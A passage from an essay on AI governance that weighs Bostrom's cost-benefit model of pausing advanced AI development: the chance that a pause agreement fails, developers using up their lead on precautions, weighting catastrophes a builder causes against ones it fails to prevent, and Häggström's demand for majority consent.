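The basic model also assumes that any agreement governments reach will last. Bostrom lists many ways an AI pause could go wrong. Some parties might continue in secret, or a military exemption could move the work out of public view. Companies could keep improving chips and algorithms during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. A pause that comes too early could make people unwilling to try again when it matters more.

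Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that the agreement fails. If failure returns everyone to the original choice, the threshold for λ, with h at 0.2 per cent, rises from 2.25 to 3 per cent a year. If failure instead sets off a hurried race with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, the average risk after an agreement is 6.5 per cent, and λ must exceed 5.1 per cent a year. If the chance of this kind of failure is above 44 per cent, the agreement is more dangerous than building now, however soon it arrives.

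The durability of an agreement can therefore matter as much as its likelihood. Governments might reach a weak agreement sooner by leaving out inspections, but a higher λ doesn't help if the agreement is likely to end in a race. An agreement can also last too long. Bostrom worries that a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should, in which case people would lose the benefits of AI and remain exposed to the background danger.

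He considers it relatively safe for a leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. This avoids most of the problems on his list but limits how long the pause can last. An agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period could last longer, and he suggests that inspectors could check that the biggest data centres were idle.

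### When expected risk does not settle the matter

All these calculations compare total risks, but many people think it also matters who causes a catastrophe. A company that builds an AI that kills everyone has killed them, whereas if it waits and a terrorist releases a pathogen, it has at most failed to save the victims. Lazar's doubts about harming bystanders also support this view.

The model could include this by counting a catastrophe that the builder causes twice as heavily as one it fails to prevent. With h at 0.2 per cent, the threshold then falls from 2.25 to 0.9 per cent a year. The effect on the argument about rivals is much greater. In the earlier example, the rival's AI had a 15 per cent risk and one's own had 10 per cent, which now counts as 20, so waiting would be better even with no prospect of a treaty. Someone who thinks a government is as responsible for what it allows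 as for what it does would reject the extra weight.

On a stricter view, no one may impose a serious risk of death on the whole world without permission, whatever the expected benefit. Bostrom notes that the probability in his model could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In the model, a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone is then equivalent to the certain death of 800 million people. Hardly anyone would support killing 800 million people to give the rest longer lives. One can reply that a risk shared by everyone is fairer than a scheme that picks out victims, and that developing a technology is different from setting out to kill. But for anyone who cares about future generations, the shared risk is worse, because it could leave no one alive.

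Häggström would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before developers build risky AI. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban. A majority could still endanger people who had refused, and getting its consent would need collective political action on a scale that no treaty has required. A developer who says that governments cannot agree on a treaty could hardly expect them to organise a worldwide vote, so on Häggström's view the slowness of politics is a reason not to build.
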